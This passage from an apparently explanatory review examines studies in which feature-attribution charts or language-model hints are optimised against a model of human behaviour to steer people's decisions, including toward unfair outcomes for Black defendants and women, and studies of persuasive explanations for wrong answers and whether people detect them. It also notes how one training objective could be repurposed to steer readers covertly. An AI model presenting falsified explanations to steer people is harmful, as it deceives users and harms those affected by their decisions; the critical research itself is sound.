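Averaging gives no such guarantee for the predicted decision. Suppose people distrust a recommendation when two bars differ greatly in length, whichever is longer, so that $z = 1 - 4\,|e_1 - e_2|$. A two-layer network can represent this rule with two hidden units. Three runs end at (0.8, −0.2) and two at (−0.2, 0.8). Each result has a positive sum and a 95% predicted chance of "no", the decision the adversary wants. But the adversary would display their average, (0.4, 0.2), where the bars are similar in length and the model predicts "yes" with a probability of 55%.

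This cannot happen with the logistic model in the earlier example, because the $z$ of the average is the average of the five values of $z$. It could happen with Li and Yin's network, which has a hidden layer. Running the behaviour model on the averaged scores would reveal the problem, but Li and Yin do not report this check.

The step limit also weakens the search. A hundred steps of size 0.01 can move the scores by at most $100 \times 0.01 = 1$ times the length of the largest gradient along the way. In the three-feature example, that length never exceeds 1.53. Even without the constraint, a search from the original scores would need about 550 steps to reach the threshold of 0.1, so the limit would stop it first. Li and Yin do not report how many of their searches reached the threshold.

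Their training settings suggest that the gradients could be small. They used Adam, an optimisation algorithm that typically changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per update. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and about 80 updates, a weight in the income network would move by only about 0.01. Many small changes can still add up across a network, and large feature values can make its output more sensitive to the scores. But if the output is not very sensitive to them, the final scores will stay close to their starting values.

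Those starting points are drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1. Each has a standard deviation of 0.58, and the average of five has a standard deviation of 0.26. In the two-feature SHAP example earlier, the honest scores were only +0.28 and −0.12. Some bars in a manipulated chart could therefore be mostly leftover noise, particularly for features to which the behaviour model barely responds. To separate the effect of the search from the effect of replacing informative scores with noise, researchers would need a comparison group that sees averaged random scores, which Li and Yin did not have.

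A longer search can also move the scores further from those in the training data, and the behaviour model is less reliable there. A search that follows only the model's predictions tends to find scores for which the model wrongly predicts the decision the adversary wants. Stopping at 90% confidence or after 100 steps limits how far the search can exploit these errors.

### Training a language model on predicted human decisions

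Attribution scores are numbers, so a program can change them by tiny amounts and follow the gradient. It cannot change a sentence this way. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model write several explanations and score them with a model of human responses. They then train the language model to make the higher-scoring explanations more likely. They want the explanations to help people find the correct answer.

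In their task, a volunteer reads a short social-media post and judges whether a person or an AI system wrote it. The language model supplies two to six hints, each beginning "Look for", but no verdict. The hints direct attention to wording in the post. They are not feature attributions and do not describe how an AI model calculated anything.

To train the response model, Shu and colleagues collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who saw hints written by three commercial language models. The volunteers were right only 51.3% of the time. The response model uses Qwen 3.6, an open language model with 27 billion parameters, to turn each post and its hints into a list of 5,120 numbers. Five small neural networks then estimate how likely a reader is to answer "AI", and the program averages their estimates.

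This response model correctly predicted 71.0% of decisions about posts outside its training data. A version without the hints correctly predicted 60.8%, which is good evidence that the hints helped to predict people's answers.

However, the 71.0% is surprisingly high. Shu and colleagues calculated a maximum of 72.9% by choosing the majority answer for each combination of post and hints. But they had only about four decisions per combination, and even the majority answer among four coin tosses matches 69% of the tosses on average. The true maximum for new decisions should therefore be well below 72.9%, so 71.0% is hard to explain unless the test posts happened to be easier to predict or one of the figures is wrong.

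The training objective is to maximise the average of

$$r(x, e, y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \;-\; \gamma\, \text{len}(e), \qquad r = \max\{1 + \log q,\; -5\}.$$

Here $x$ is the post, $e$ the hints, $y$ the correct answer, and $q$ the predicted probability that a reader will answer correctly. The reward $r$ is 0.89 when $q$ is 0.9, 0.31 when $q$ is 0.5 and −1.30 when $q$ is 0.1. The logarithm penalizes misleading hints heavily, since the reward drops far more when $q$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1 than it increases when $q$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The floor of −5 applies only when $q$ is below about 0.0025, and it keeps a few extreme predictions from dominating the training.

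The other two terms regularise the training, which means they penalise some ways of increasing the reward. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the trained model $\pi_\theta$ differs from the original Qwen model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the probabilities it gives to different wordings. Its weight $\beta$ is 0.04. The last term subtracts $\gamma = 0.001$ for every token, which is a word or part of a word.

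For each post, the language model writes eight sets of hints. The training program calculates each set's reward, subtracts the average of the eight rewards and divides by their standard deviation. It then makes the sets with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Li and Yin's program has to run a new search for every case, but the trained language model can write hints for a new post straight away. It no longer needs the correct answer or the response model.

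Shu and colleagues' method is mathematically closer to Li and Yin's than they suggest. They say that Li and Yin's method pursues a chosen response without clarifying the truth, but above the floor, their own reward is exactly $1 - \mathcal{L}_{\text{behavior}}$, with the correct answer as the target decision. Replacing $y$ with another target during training would give an objective for steering people towards that answer. The divergence term would help to disguise the result, because it keeps the wording close to an ordinary language model's. Shu and colleagues did not test this use, so how well it would work is unknown.

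The reward depends only on the reader's predicted answer, so it also doesn't measure whether the hints are accurate or useful. On AI-written posts in the original data, volunteers were right 65.3% of the time when the hints emphasised signs of AI writing, but only 37.3% when they emphasised signs of human writing. Shu and colleagues caution that this comparison does not isolate the effect of the hints, because the posts differed too. Still, the gap is what one would expect if readers tended to adopt whichever answer the hints implied.

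Li and Yin average five searches through one behaviour model, so a mistake in that model can affect all five. Shu and colleagues instead average the outputs of five networks for each prediction, so wording that exploits a mistake in one network gains less if the other four do not share it. The networks may still share mistakes, because all five learned from the same data and receive the same representation from Qwen.

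Shu and colleagues tested the trained language model in an experiment with 693 new participants and 678 new posts. One group saw hints from the Qwen model trained with their method, and the other three saw hints from the same model trained in other ways. The accuracies below are estimates that adjust for differences between participants and posts.

| What the training rewarded | Participants | Estimated accuracy of people's decisions |
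|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions predicted from human data | 230 | 63.7% |
| Correct decisions predicted from answers by a language model posing as a participant | 136 | 55.1% |
| Correct verdicts by the language model itself | 119 | 54.6% |
| Hints preferred by an AI judge | 208 | 51.0% |

The first two rows differ only in the source of the response model's training data, so the gain of almost nine percentage points came from using data from real people. When the language model simulated a participant, it was right 76.4% of the time, far more often than real people, so its answers did not reliably show which hints people needed.

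The differences between the first group and each of the others are statistically significant, but every group saw hints, so the experiment does not show whether people with the best hints did better than they would have done alone. Shu and colleagues attribute the unequal group sizes to random assignment, but equal chances would almost never produce groups as different as 230 and 119 from 693 people. Either participants were more likely to be assigned to some groups than others, which would be harmless, or more people dropped out of some groups than others, which could have biased the comparison.

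## Measured effects on people's decisions

Li and Yin showed their manipulated explanations to new participants in two experiments. They tried to make people's decisions unfair to a particular group in one experiment and more accurate in the other. Both experiments followed the training study's procedure, with 15 decisions per person and the same kind of explanation throughout.

### Steering decisions against a group

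In the adversarial experiment, the target decision depended only on the case's group, not on the AI recommendation or the correct answer.

| Task | Target "yes" | Target "no" | SHAP | LIME | Manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Men | Women | 86 | 65 | 82 |
| Will reoffend | Black defendants | White defendants | 89 | 71 | 92 |
| Text is biased | Democratic-leaning texts | Republican-leaning texts | 60 | 59 | 71 |
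| Text is toxic | Texts with white victims | Texts with Black victims | 88 | 85 | 65 |

The last three columns give the number of participants who saw each kind of explanation. Li and Yin assigned the explanations at random, and everyone who judged a given case saw the same AI recommendation for it, so the groups differed systematically only in the scores they saw. Across both experiments, 78 people failed attention checks, and it is unclear whether the group sizes include them.

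### How FPRD and FNRD measure unfairness

A participant's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of cases with the correct answer "no" that the participant answers "yes". The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of cases with the correct answer "yes" that the participant answers "no". For recidivism, the two measures of unfairness are

$$\text{FPRD} = \text{FPR}_{\text{white}} - \text{FPR}_{\text{Black}}, \qquad \text{FNRD} = \text{FNR}_{\text{white}} - \text{FNR}_{\text{Black}}.$$

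A difference of zero means the participant makes this kind of error equally often for both groups. In every task, Li and Yin subtract the error rate for the group they pushed towards "yes" from the error rate for the group they pushed towards "no". A successful attack therefore lowers FPRD and raises FNRD.

Suppose a participant judges 15 defendants and makes these errors:

| | Black, did not reoffend | White, did not reoffend | Black, reoffended | White, reoffended |
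|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Errors with honest scores | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Errors with manipulated scores | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With honest scores, FPRD is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0 and FNRD is 1/3 − 1/4 = +0.08. With manipulated scores, FPRD is 1/4 − 2/4 = −0.25 and FNRD is 2/3 − 1/4 = +0.42. Only two of the 15 answers differ between the two cases, so a single participant's values are weak evidence and the experiment has to average over many people.

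### What changed in the adversarial experiment

Li and Yin calculated both measures for each participant and compared the groups by regression. For FPRD, the regression has roughly this form:

$$\text{FPRD}_j = \alpha + \beta_S\,\text{SHAP}_j + \beta_L\,\text{LIME}_j + \gamma^{\top} c_j + \varepsilon_j.$$

$\text{SHAP}_j$ is 1 if participant $j$ saw SHAP scores and 0 otherwise, and $\text{LIME}_j$ is the same for LIME scores. The coefficients $\beta_S$ and $\beta_L$ therefore measure how much participants who saw SHAP and LIME scores, respectively, differed from those who saw manipulated scores. The list $c_j$ contains the participant's age, race, gender, education, knowledge of AI explanations and trust in AI models. It also contains the FPRD of the AI recommendations the participant saw, because someone who accepts unfair recommendations will make unfair decisions whatever scores they see.

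| Task | Effect of manipulated scores on FPRD | Effect on FNRD |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Less fair, p < 0.05 | None reported |
| Recidivism | Less fair, p < 0.05 | None reported |
| Biased text | None reported | Less fair, p < 0.01 |
| Toxic text | Less fair, p < 0.1 | None reported |

Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the manipulation had no effect. Three of the eight combinations show an effect at the usual threshold of 0.05, and Li and Yin call the result for toxic text marginally significant.

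They plot the average FPRD and FNRD for each group but do not give the numerical averages or the regression coefficients. The p-values and group sizes still allow a rough estimate of the effects. If each participant saw about four cases of each of the four types in the example and got 30% of them wrong, chance alone would give individual FPRD values a standard deviation of about 0.32, and the difference between two groups in the income or recidivism task would have a standard error of about 0.05. A p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 then corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.10 to 0.13. For biased text, where the groups were smaller and the p-value was below 0.01, the difference would be about 0.15 or more. If people also differ in how biased they are to begin with, both the standard errors and these estimates are larger.

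A change of 0.10 in FPRD could mean that people wrongly expect five more of every 100 Black non-reoffenders to reoffend, and five fewer of every 100 white ones. Each participant judges about eight non-reoffenders, so this is about two changed answers for every five participants. Li and Yin conclude that people are "easily influenced", which seems too strong for an effect of this size. The same effect could still do a lot of harm in a court system. Among 1,000 Black defendants who would not have reoffended, judges would wrongly expect 50 more to reoffend.

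### Why only one measure changed in each task

No task has a reported effect on both FPRD and FNRD, which is odd at first sight. The target did not depend on the correct answer, so the manipulated scores should have pushed people the same way whether or not a defendant went on to reoffend. That should have changed both measures, because FPRD depends on decisions about defendants who did not reoffend and FNRD on decisions about those who did.

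The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect reliably. If the true change is 0.10 and the standard error is 0.05, a test will reach p < 0.05 only about half the time. Eight such tests would produce about four significant results, close to the three that Li and Yin found. But the results are also consistent with a manipulation that works only in some tasks or on some kinds of cases.

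Li and Yin do not report the share of decisions that matched the target, which would more directly measure how often people do what the adversary wants. Because this measure uses all 15 of a participant's decisions at once, it would also raise the chance of detecting an effect of the same size from about 50% to almost 80%.

Testing eight combinations also makes false positives more likely. If the manipulation had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of three or more p-values below 0.05 would be about 0.6%, so luck is a poor explanation for the results as a whole. The Bonferroni correction, a standard way to judge individual results when there are several tests, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.006 here. The income and recidivism results would probably miss this threshold, and the biased-text result might meet it. The evidence that manipulated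 scores can make people's decisions less fair is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular task.

With only 15 cases each, some participants may have seen no case of a type needed to calculate one of the rates. If white reoffenders made up 10% of the cases and each participant saw a random selection, about 21% of participants would see no white reoffenders, and their FNRD would be undefined. Li and Yin do not say how they balanced the cases or what they did with undefined values, which adds to the uncertainty.

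The regression also adjusts for trust. Participants reported their background and knowledge of AI before they started, but they were asked about trust in a survey at the end. By then the explanations may already have changed their trust, as the ratings for toxic text suggest. If a manipulated chart makes people distrust the AI model and therefore fall back on their own prejudices, a regression that compares only people with equal trust would miss this part of the effect. The adjustment can also create false differences, because people who still trust the model after seeing strange charts may differ from those who trust it after seeing ordinary ones. Repeating the regression without the trust variable would show how much this matters.

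### Steering people towards accurate decisions

For the benign experiment, Li and Yin set the targets by combining the AI model's prediction with a person's likely unaided answer, which they predicted with the networks fitted to unaided decisions. They could not use the correct answers as targets because a real decision aid does not have them.

They compared six ways of combining the two and chose one by Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, which rests on Bayes' rule. Let $m(x)$ be the AI model's probability for "yes" and $h$ the person's answer. The odds that the correct answer $y$ is "yes" are then

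$$\frac{P(y=1 \mid h, x)}{P(y=-1 \mid h, x)} = \frac{m(x)}{1-m(x)} \cdot \frac{P(h \mid y=1)}{P(h \mid y=-1)}.$$

If the AI model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, the odds of "yes" are 1.5. Suppose the person answers "no" and is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is correct. The last fraction is then 0.3/0.7 = 0.43, the combined odds are 0.64, and the target becomes "no". If the person is right only 55% of the time, the combined odds are 1.23 and the target stays "yes". When people are equally accurate whichever answer is correct, the target differs from the AI model's answer only if the model's confidence is lower than the person's accuracy.

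| Task | Unaided human answer | AI model | Combined target | Participants who saw the benign scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61% | 73% | 76% | 77 |
| Recidivism | 54% | 58% | 61% | 84 |
| Biased text | 55% | 80% | 81% | 69 |
| Toxic text | 76% | 86% | 86% | 46 |

The percentages are accuracies on the cases that Li and Yin set aside for the experiment. People who saw the benign scores were significantly more accurate than those who saw SHAP or LIME scores in the income, recidivism and biased-text tasks. The difference was not significant for toxic text.

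Li and Yin suggest that people were already good at recognising toxic text, with an average accuracy above 80% when they saw honest scores. Another possible reason is that the target was no more accurate than the AI model, as the table shows. Even participants who followed the target every time would have reached only 86%, a gain of less than six percentage points. With only 46 people in the benign group, a difference had to exceed about three points to be significant, so an effect large enough to help in the other tasks could easily have been missed here.

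### Whether reliance became more appropriate

Li and Yin wanted people to accept the AI recommendation when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. They therefore plotted overreliance (accepting a wrong recommendation) and underreliance (rejecting a correct one) as well as accuracy, but their written results discuss only accuracy. On a yes-or-no question, every error is one or the other, so a gain in accuracy means that at least one of them fell, though the other may have risen.

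Suppose an AI model is right about 80 of 100 texts, and people shown honest scores accept 75% of its correct recommendations and 60% of its wrong ones. They get 68 texts right, 60 by accepting correct recommendations and 8 by rejecting wrong ones. If new scores raise the acceptance rates to 85% and 70%, people get 68 + 6 = 74 right. They become more accurate by following the AI more often, including when it is wrong.

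Something like this probably explains much of the benign result. The combined target was at most three percentage points more accurate than the AI model, and for biased text it would overrule the model only when the model's confidence was below about 55%. The target was therefore probably the same as the AI recommendation in most cases. Consistent with this, the sum of the scores in the biased-text task correlated with the AI prediction at 0.89 for the benign charts and 0.73 for the adversarial ones. The experiment is better evidence that altered scores can get people to follow a fairly good model than that they can teach people when to reject it.

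Li and Yin recruited the benign group separately and appear to have compared it with the SHAP and LIME groups from the adversarial experiment. The groups may therefore have differed for reasons other than the scores, such as who was using the platform that week. The regression adjusts for participants' backgrounds and the accuracy of the AI recommendations they saw, but it cannot adjust for unmeasured differences.

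### The missing comparison groups

Neither experiment had a group that saw random scores. In the experiment on defendants, random scores would have no connection with race, so they would not directly push people's answers about Black and white defendants in opposite directions. They could do so indirectly if people who found the chart useless relied more on stereotypes or on an unfair AI recommendation. In the benign experiment, anything that made people follow the AI more would probably have raised accuracy in the income and biased-text tasks, because the AI model was much more accurate than an unaided person.

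In the recidivism task, the LIME group partly controls for the mismatch between the charts and the AI recommendation. The correlation between the sum of the scores and the AI prediction was 0.40 for LIME, 0.38 for the adversarial scores and 0.97 for SHAP. LIME charts and manipulated charts therefore matched the recommendation about equally poorly, but people who saw the manipulated ones made less fair decisions. The mismatch alone is thus unlikely to have caused the unfairness. The comparison does not rule out other effects of replacing informative scores with uninformative ones, because LIME scores still depend on how the model uses each feature.

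*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation as the causal effect of giving it to people. Li and Yin cannot measure this effect because they compare explanations with each other and have no group that saw only the recommendation. Their benign scores may have helped people, or the SHAP and LIME scores may have distracted people while the benign scores did less harm.

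Guo and colleagues also consider an ideal decision maker who knows how cases, predictions and correct answers are related. They prove that an explanation computed from the case and the prediction cannot improve this person's decisions, because it gives them no new information. By the same reasoning, manipulated scores would not mislead this person, because a program computes them from the case, the recommendation and some random numbers. Both the harm and the benefit that Li and Yin measured must therefore come from the ways real people fall short of this ideal, and researchers need experiments to measure how large those effects are.

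It would also help to compare the optimised scores with crude alternatives that need no behaviour model. Researchers could show a chart in which every bar supports the AI recommendation in the benign experiment, and lengthen all the bars that favour the target in the adversarial one. If these charts worked just as well, anyone who controlled the display could steer people without first collecting data on their behaviour, which would make the threat worse. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) has a similar design, in which 233 participants interacted with a neutral AI agent, a manipulative one, or a manipulative one with additional strategies. Comparing the two manipulative agents shows what the strategies add.

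It would also help to record people's answers before they see any advice, as *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) did. This shows who switched, whereas Li and Yin's participants gave a single answer with everything already on the screen. But committing to an answer first may change how people treat the explanation.

None of these groups would have been expensive. At Li and Yin's rates, the base pay for 80 more participants is $96.

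### Related experiments since 2024

No direct replication of Li and Yin's experiments seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest support for the optimisation itself comes from Shu and colleagues, whose participants did better with hints trained on real human decisions than with hints trained on simulated ones. Their experiment used written hints and aimed to help participants, but it isolates the contribution of a human behaviour model much better than Li and Yin's experiments do.

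Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, found that people changed their beliefs about misinformation more often after deceptive explanations than after honest ones. This makes it more plausible that an explanation chosen for its effect can influence people more than an honest one. But the effect may differ in size for feature-attribution charts, because a written explanation can invent facts and arguments, while a bar chart can only change how much weight each visible fact seems to have.

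Fan and colleagues study the most similar threat. They write that no earlier work had examined whether an adversary can manipulate human judgement purely through the framing of explanations, but Li and Yin had already tested something very similar with feature scores. Fan and colleagues compared trust in wrong answers with persuasive explanations to trust in correct answers with ordinary ones, so both the answer and the explanation changed. Measuring the effect of the persuasive wording alone would require showing the same wrong answer with an ordinary explanation. Li and Yin's adversarial experiment better isolates the explanation's effect because it keeps the recommendation fixed.

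### Whether benign manipulation is defensible

Participants in the benign experiment did not know that the scores had been chosen to influence them. Li and Yin later told everyone who had seen manipulated explanations that the scores did not represent the AI model's reasons. A company that used the method in a real decision aid might never tell its users that the explanations were manipulated.

There are reasons to think this could be acceptable. No chart is neutral, since even correct SHAP values depend on a reference group that somebody has to choose. Defendants or applicants usually have the most at stake, and they benefit from accurate decisions whether or not the decision maker has seen the true scores. Designers already adjust what people see for similar reasons. Li and Yin cite Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, who used a behaviour model to adjust an AI model's displayed confidence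 so that people would trust the model to the right degree.

Displaying a false description is different from choosing between two accurate ones. The chart is supposed to show how the AI model reached its answer. A judge who repeats the chart's reasons in a ruling will be saying something untrue, and a defendant who appeals will be arguing against factors that the model didn't use. The judge remains responsible for the decision but can no longer check part of the basis for it.

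The method also steers people towards wrong answers in many cases. Li and Yin's combined target was wrong for 24 of every 100 people in the income task and 39 of every 100 defendants in the recidivism task. The program has no way to identify these cases, so it steers people towards the target in them too. The person being steered might have known better, since, as Guo and colleagues point out, a doctor can observe things about a patient that are missing from the model's data. The target doesn't include that knowledge, because its "human" part is a network's prediction of what a typical person would say.

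The strongest objection to secret steering is that an honest alternative exists. If the combined answer is more accurate than the AI model, the decision aid can display it as the recommendation, with an explanation of how it was produced. Decision makers could then accept or reject it knowing what it is. Secret steering would be easier to defend if people ignored the open version and the stakes were high, but Li and Yin did not test an open version. They also did not test a middle course, in which users know that the program selects the scores to help them decide accurately but do not know how it changed a particular chart. Without such tests, the gain in accuracy does not justify deceiving the people who are accountable for the decisions.

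## Whether people notice altered explanations

Secret steering would be hard to sustain if users noticed something wrong with the explanations. Li and Yin looked for signs of this in a survey after participants had finished their 15 cases, and concluded that people generally fail to detect the manipulation. The survey supports a weaker conclusion, because it included no question about whether the scores looked wrong.

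### Ratings of honest and manipulated scores

Participants gave six ratings from 1 to 5.

| Rating | What the participant judged |
|---|---|
| Alignment | How well the explanations fit their own understanding of the problem |
| Usefulness | How much the explanations helped them decide |
| Transparency | How well the explanations revealed the AI model's decision process |
| Comprehensibility | How easy the explanations were to understand |
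| Satisfaction | How satisfied they were with the explanations |
| Trust | Whether they would trust the AI model's decision based on the explanations |

In the adversarial experiment, participants who saw manipulated scores and those who saw honest scores gave ratings that almost never differed significantly. The two exceptions were in the toxic-text task, where participants who saw manipulated scores gave lower alignment ratings than those who saw LIME scores (p < 0.1) and trusted the AI model less (p < 0.01). In the benign experiment, Li and Yin found no significant differences in any of the six ratings.

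The lower trust in the toxic-text task may be due to chance. Six ratings in four tasks, each compared with two honest methods, give 48 comparisons. If none of the true differences were real and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.01 would still be about 38%. The difference could also be real. Without help, people did much better at judging toxic text than at the other tasks, so they may have seen that the bars emphasised the wrong words.

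### What similar ratings leave open

The difference in ratings can be non-significant even when a fair number of people are suspicious. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the difference in average rating between the manipulated and SHAP groups in the income task has a standard error of 0.15. Suppose one in five participants in the manipulated group noticed something odd in the charts and lowered a rating by 1.5 points. The group's average would fall by 0.3, and the comparison would reach p < 0.05 only about half the time.

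To show that two groups gave practically the same ratings, researchers use an equivalence test. They decide in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. Li and Yin do not report such a test. With groups of this size, a true difference of up to about 0.3 points would be possible even if the average ratings were identical.

Adjusting for trust is a problem here, as it was for the fairness results. A person who finds a chart strange may both trust the model less and find the chart less useful, and the adjustment would hide part of that reaction.

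Participants could also notice something odd without giving a low rating. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so those shown a manipulated chart had no honest one to compare it with. Someone who saw a heavy criminal record counting in a defendant's favour could blame a bad AI model, or assume that AI models often work in surprising ways. They might still find the chart easy to understand.

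The transparency rating is especially hard to interpret because participants never saw the decision process that the explanations were supposed to reveal. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) similarly asked people whether each explanation helped them understand how a language model had reached its answer. Participants called only 56.5% of the reasoning traces helpful, the lowest share for any type of explanation. These traces are the text a model produces while working towards its answer, so they should be closest to the real process. Explanations written afterwards, independently of that process, received the highest ratings. People evidently rated how clear or convincing an explanation was, since they could not check where it came from.

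An experiment with uninformative explanations shows more directly how ratings can fail to reflect a real difference. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to start drawing Social Security, the state pension. In ten practice cases, everyone learned the correct answer after choosing. One group also received informative explanations of the answer, another received explanations that contained no new information, and the third received none. All three groups then solved ten new cases without help.

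Participants were equally satisfied with the informative and the empty explanations, but those who had read the informative ones made significantly smaller errors in the new cases (p = 0.0025). Satisfaction ratings alone would not have shown this difference. The empty explanations were not false, however, so this experiment does not test whether people can recognise a misleading one.

### What a direct test would ask

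In a direct test, researchers would tell participants that someone has altered some of the charts and ask which ones. They would have to count false alarms as well as correct detections, because participants who flagged 60% of the altered charts and 55% of the unaltered ones could hardly tell the two apart.

Signal detection theory, a standard approach to such tests, measures this ability with

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate}),$$

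where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. In the example, $d' = 0.253 - 0.126 \approx 0.13$. Zero means that people cannot distinguish the charts at all. A value of 1 would correspond to flagging 69% of manipulated charts and 31% of honest ones.

Alternatively, participants could see two charts for the same case and recommendation and pick the one the explanation program produced. Guessing would be right half the time. If 80 people each judged 15 pairs, the standard error would be about 1.4 percentage points, assuming independent answers, so even an accuracy of 54% could probably be distinguished from guessing.

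These tests measure what people can do after a warning, which users of a real decision aid would not get. An open question about whether anything in the charts had seemed wrong would come closer to ordinary use if researchers asked it before mentioning manipulation. Li and Yin could have asked it just before they told participants about the altered scores.

### Why honest LIME charts make detection harder

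An alert reader could check whether the bars, added together, support the AI recommendation. Li and Yin calculated the correlation between the sum of the scores and the AI prediction, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Task | SHAP | LIME | Adversarial | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Recidivism | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
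| Biased text | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Toxic text | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |

Honest LIME scores matched the recommendation hardly better than the adversarial ones in the recidivism task, and less well in the income task.

A rough calculation shows what this means for a reader. Let half the recommendations be "yes", and let the sums follow two bell curves of equal width, centred at equal distances above zero for "yes" and below zero for "no". If $r$ is the correlation and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution, the share of charts whose bars add up to the wrong side is

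$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right).$$

By this estimate, 33% of LIME charts, 34% of adversarial charts and almost no SHAP charts contradict their recommendation in the recidivism task. In the income task, 33% of LIME charts and 24% of adversarial ones do. A reader who flagged every such chart would flag unmanipulated LIME charts at least as often as manipulated ones in the income task, and about equally often in the recidivism task. The real shares depend on how the sums were distributed, which Li and Yin do not report.

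An unaltered LIME chart can seem to contradict the AI model's recommendation because the bars leave out the constant term in LIME's linear model. If the constant is 0.35 and a defendant's scores sum to +0.10, LIME estimates a 45% chance of reoffending. The AI model recommends "will not reoffend", although the bars add up in favour of "will reoffend".

The individual bars are no easier to check, because the reader doesn't know how much the model relied on age or on the current charge. LIME can also give different scores when someone runs it again on the same defendant, so a difference between two charts for the same person would not prove that anyone had altered one.

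People used to SHAP would be more likely to notice altered explanations, because SHAP's totals nearly always fit the recommendation. Seeing several charts that did not fit might make them suspicious. Li and Yin's participants had no such experience with SHAP, so the experiments do not show whether a regular user would notice the change. An adversary who properly enforced the consistency constraint would remove this clue.

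In the toxic-text task, the correlation with the recommendation was 0.68 for adversarial scores, 0.78 for LIME scores and 0.91 for SHAP scores. Participants trusted the model less with adversarial scores than with LIME scores, but Li and Yin report no significant difference in trust between adversarial and SHAP scores. If participants were reacting to anything in the charts, it was probably not the total scores.

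### Ratings of persuasive explanations for wrong answers

Fan and colleagues collected a trust rating after every question, so their data can show when people became suspicious. Each of their 205 participants saw 40 multiple-choice exam questions from a benchmark, each with an AI system's answer and an explanation of it. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. A language model wrote the explanations, with instructions to defend the given answer in a particular style, such as with citations or a step-by-step argument. Fan and colleagues then removed the explanations that an AI judge rated least convincing.

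Their sample question is about what keeps food out of the larynx during swallowing. The AI's answer, "upward movement of the epiglottis", is wrong because the epiglottis folds down over the airway. But the explanation accurately compares the epiglottis to a lid and cites a well-known physiology textbook. A reader has to know which way the epiglottis moves to see the mistake.

Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and chose the main reason for their rating.

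| Stated reason | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Share of ratings (wrong / right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 | 65.0% / 64.5% |
| Own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 | 19.9% / 24.6% |
| Attitude to AI | 4.03 | 3.98 | 14.4% / 10.6% |

When people said they had relied on the explanation, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is −0.05 to 0.18 points, so a large difference is unlikely. When they relied on their own knowledge, they trusted right answers 1.29 points more than wrong ones.

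Fan and colleagues conclude that adversarial explanations preserve nearly all of people's trust when they rely on the explanation. However, people chose their reason after seeing the answer, so the groups in the table may partly sort people by whether they could recognise a mistake. Someone who knows about swallowing may cite that knowledge, while the people who rely on the explanation are mainly those who cannot judge the answer, so it is not surprising that they rate right and wrong answers alike. Averaged over all reasons, trust was statistically significantly lower for wrong answers (about 4.43) than for right ones (about 4.81), so people did notice some of the mistakes.

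They noticed them mostly on easy questions. Another AI model had rated the difficulty of each question beforehand.

| Difficulty | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Medium | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| High | 4.73 | 4.53 |

On hard questions, participants trusted wrong answers slightly but significantly more than right ones. Trust also varied by subject. In politics and history, it was 3.71 for wrong answers and 5.00 for right ones, whereas in business and management it was 5.07 for wrong answers and 4.56 for right ones. Participants with a bachelor's or master's degree trusted right answers almost 0.6 points more than wrong ones, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 points for those with less education. These results fit the idea that people catch a misleading explanation when they know enough to reject the answer it supports.

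Seeing many misleading explanations made people only a little more cautious. Trust fell by 0.005 points per question, or about 0.2 points over the whole session. When asked about AI in general before and after the session, 10.1% of participants moved from "somewhat trust" to "neutral" and 10.9% moved in the opposite direction, even though three-quarters of the answers they had just seen were wrong.

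Fan and colleagues also report that detecting several attacks in a row lowers trust. The average trust rating on the next question was 4.1 after one detection and nearly 2 after ten. But they counted any rating from 1 to 3 for a wrong answer as a detection, so a participant who distrusts everything will have long runs of "detections" and also give the next answer a low rating. The pattern could therefore arise even if nobody's trust changed during the study.

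These results are at most weak evidence about whether people notice altered feature-attribution charts. The answer and the explanation changed together, so participants may have given low ratings because they recognised a wrong answer, without noticing anything wrong with the explanation. In Li and Yin's experiments, by contrast, knowing the correct answer would not have revealed which charts were manipulated.

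The study also measured stated trust, and participants made no decision that could show whether they would follow the AI. In the sample question, they rated their trust in the explanation, although Fan and colleagues interpret the rating as willingness to rely on the answer. The explanations were also in prose. Readers can check a sentence about the epiglottis against a textbook, but they have no similar reference for how much a particular random forest relied on a defendant's age.

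### Random highlights on short texts

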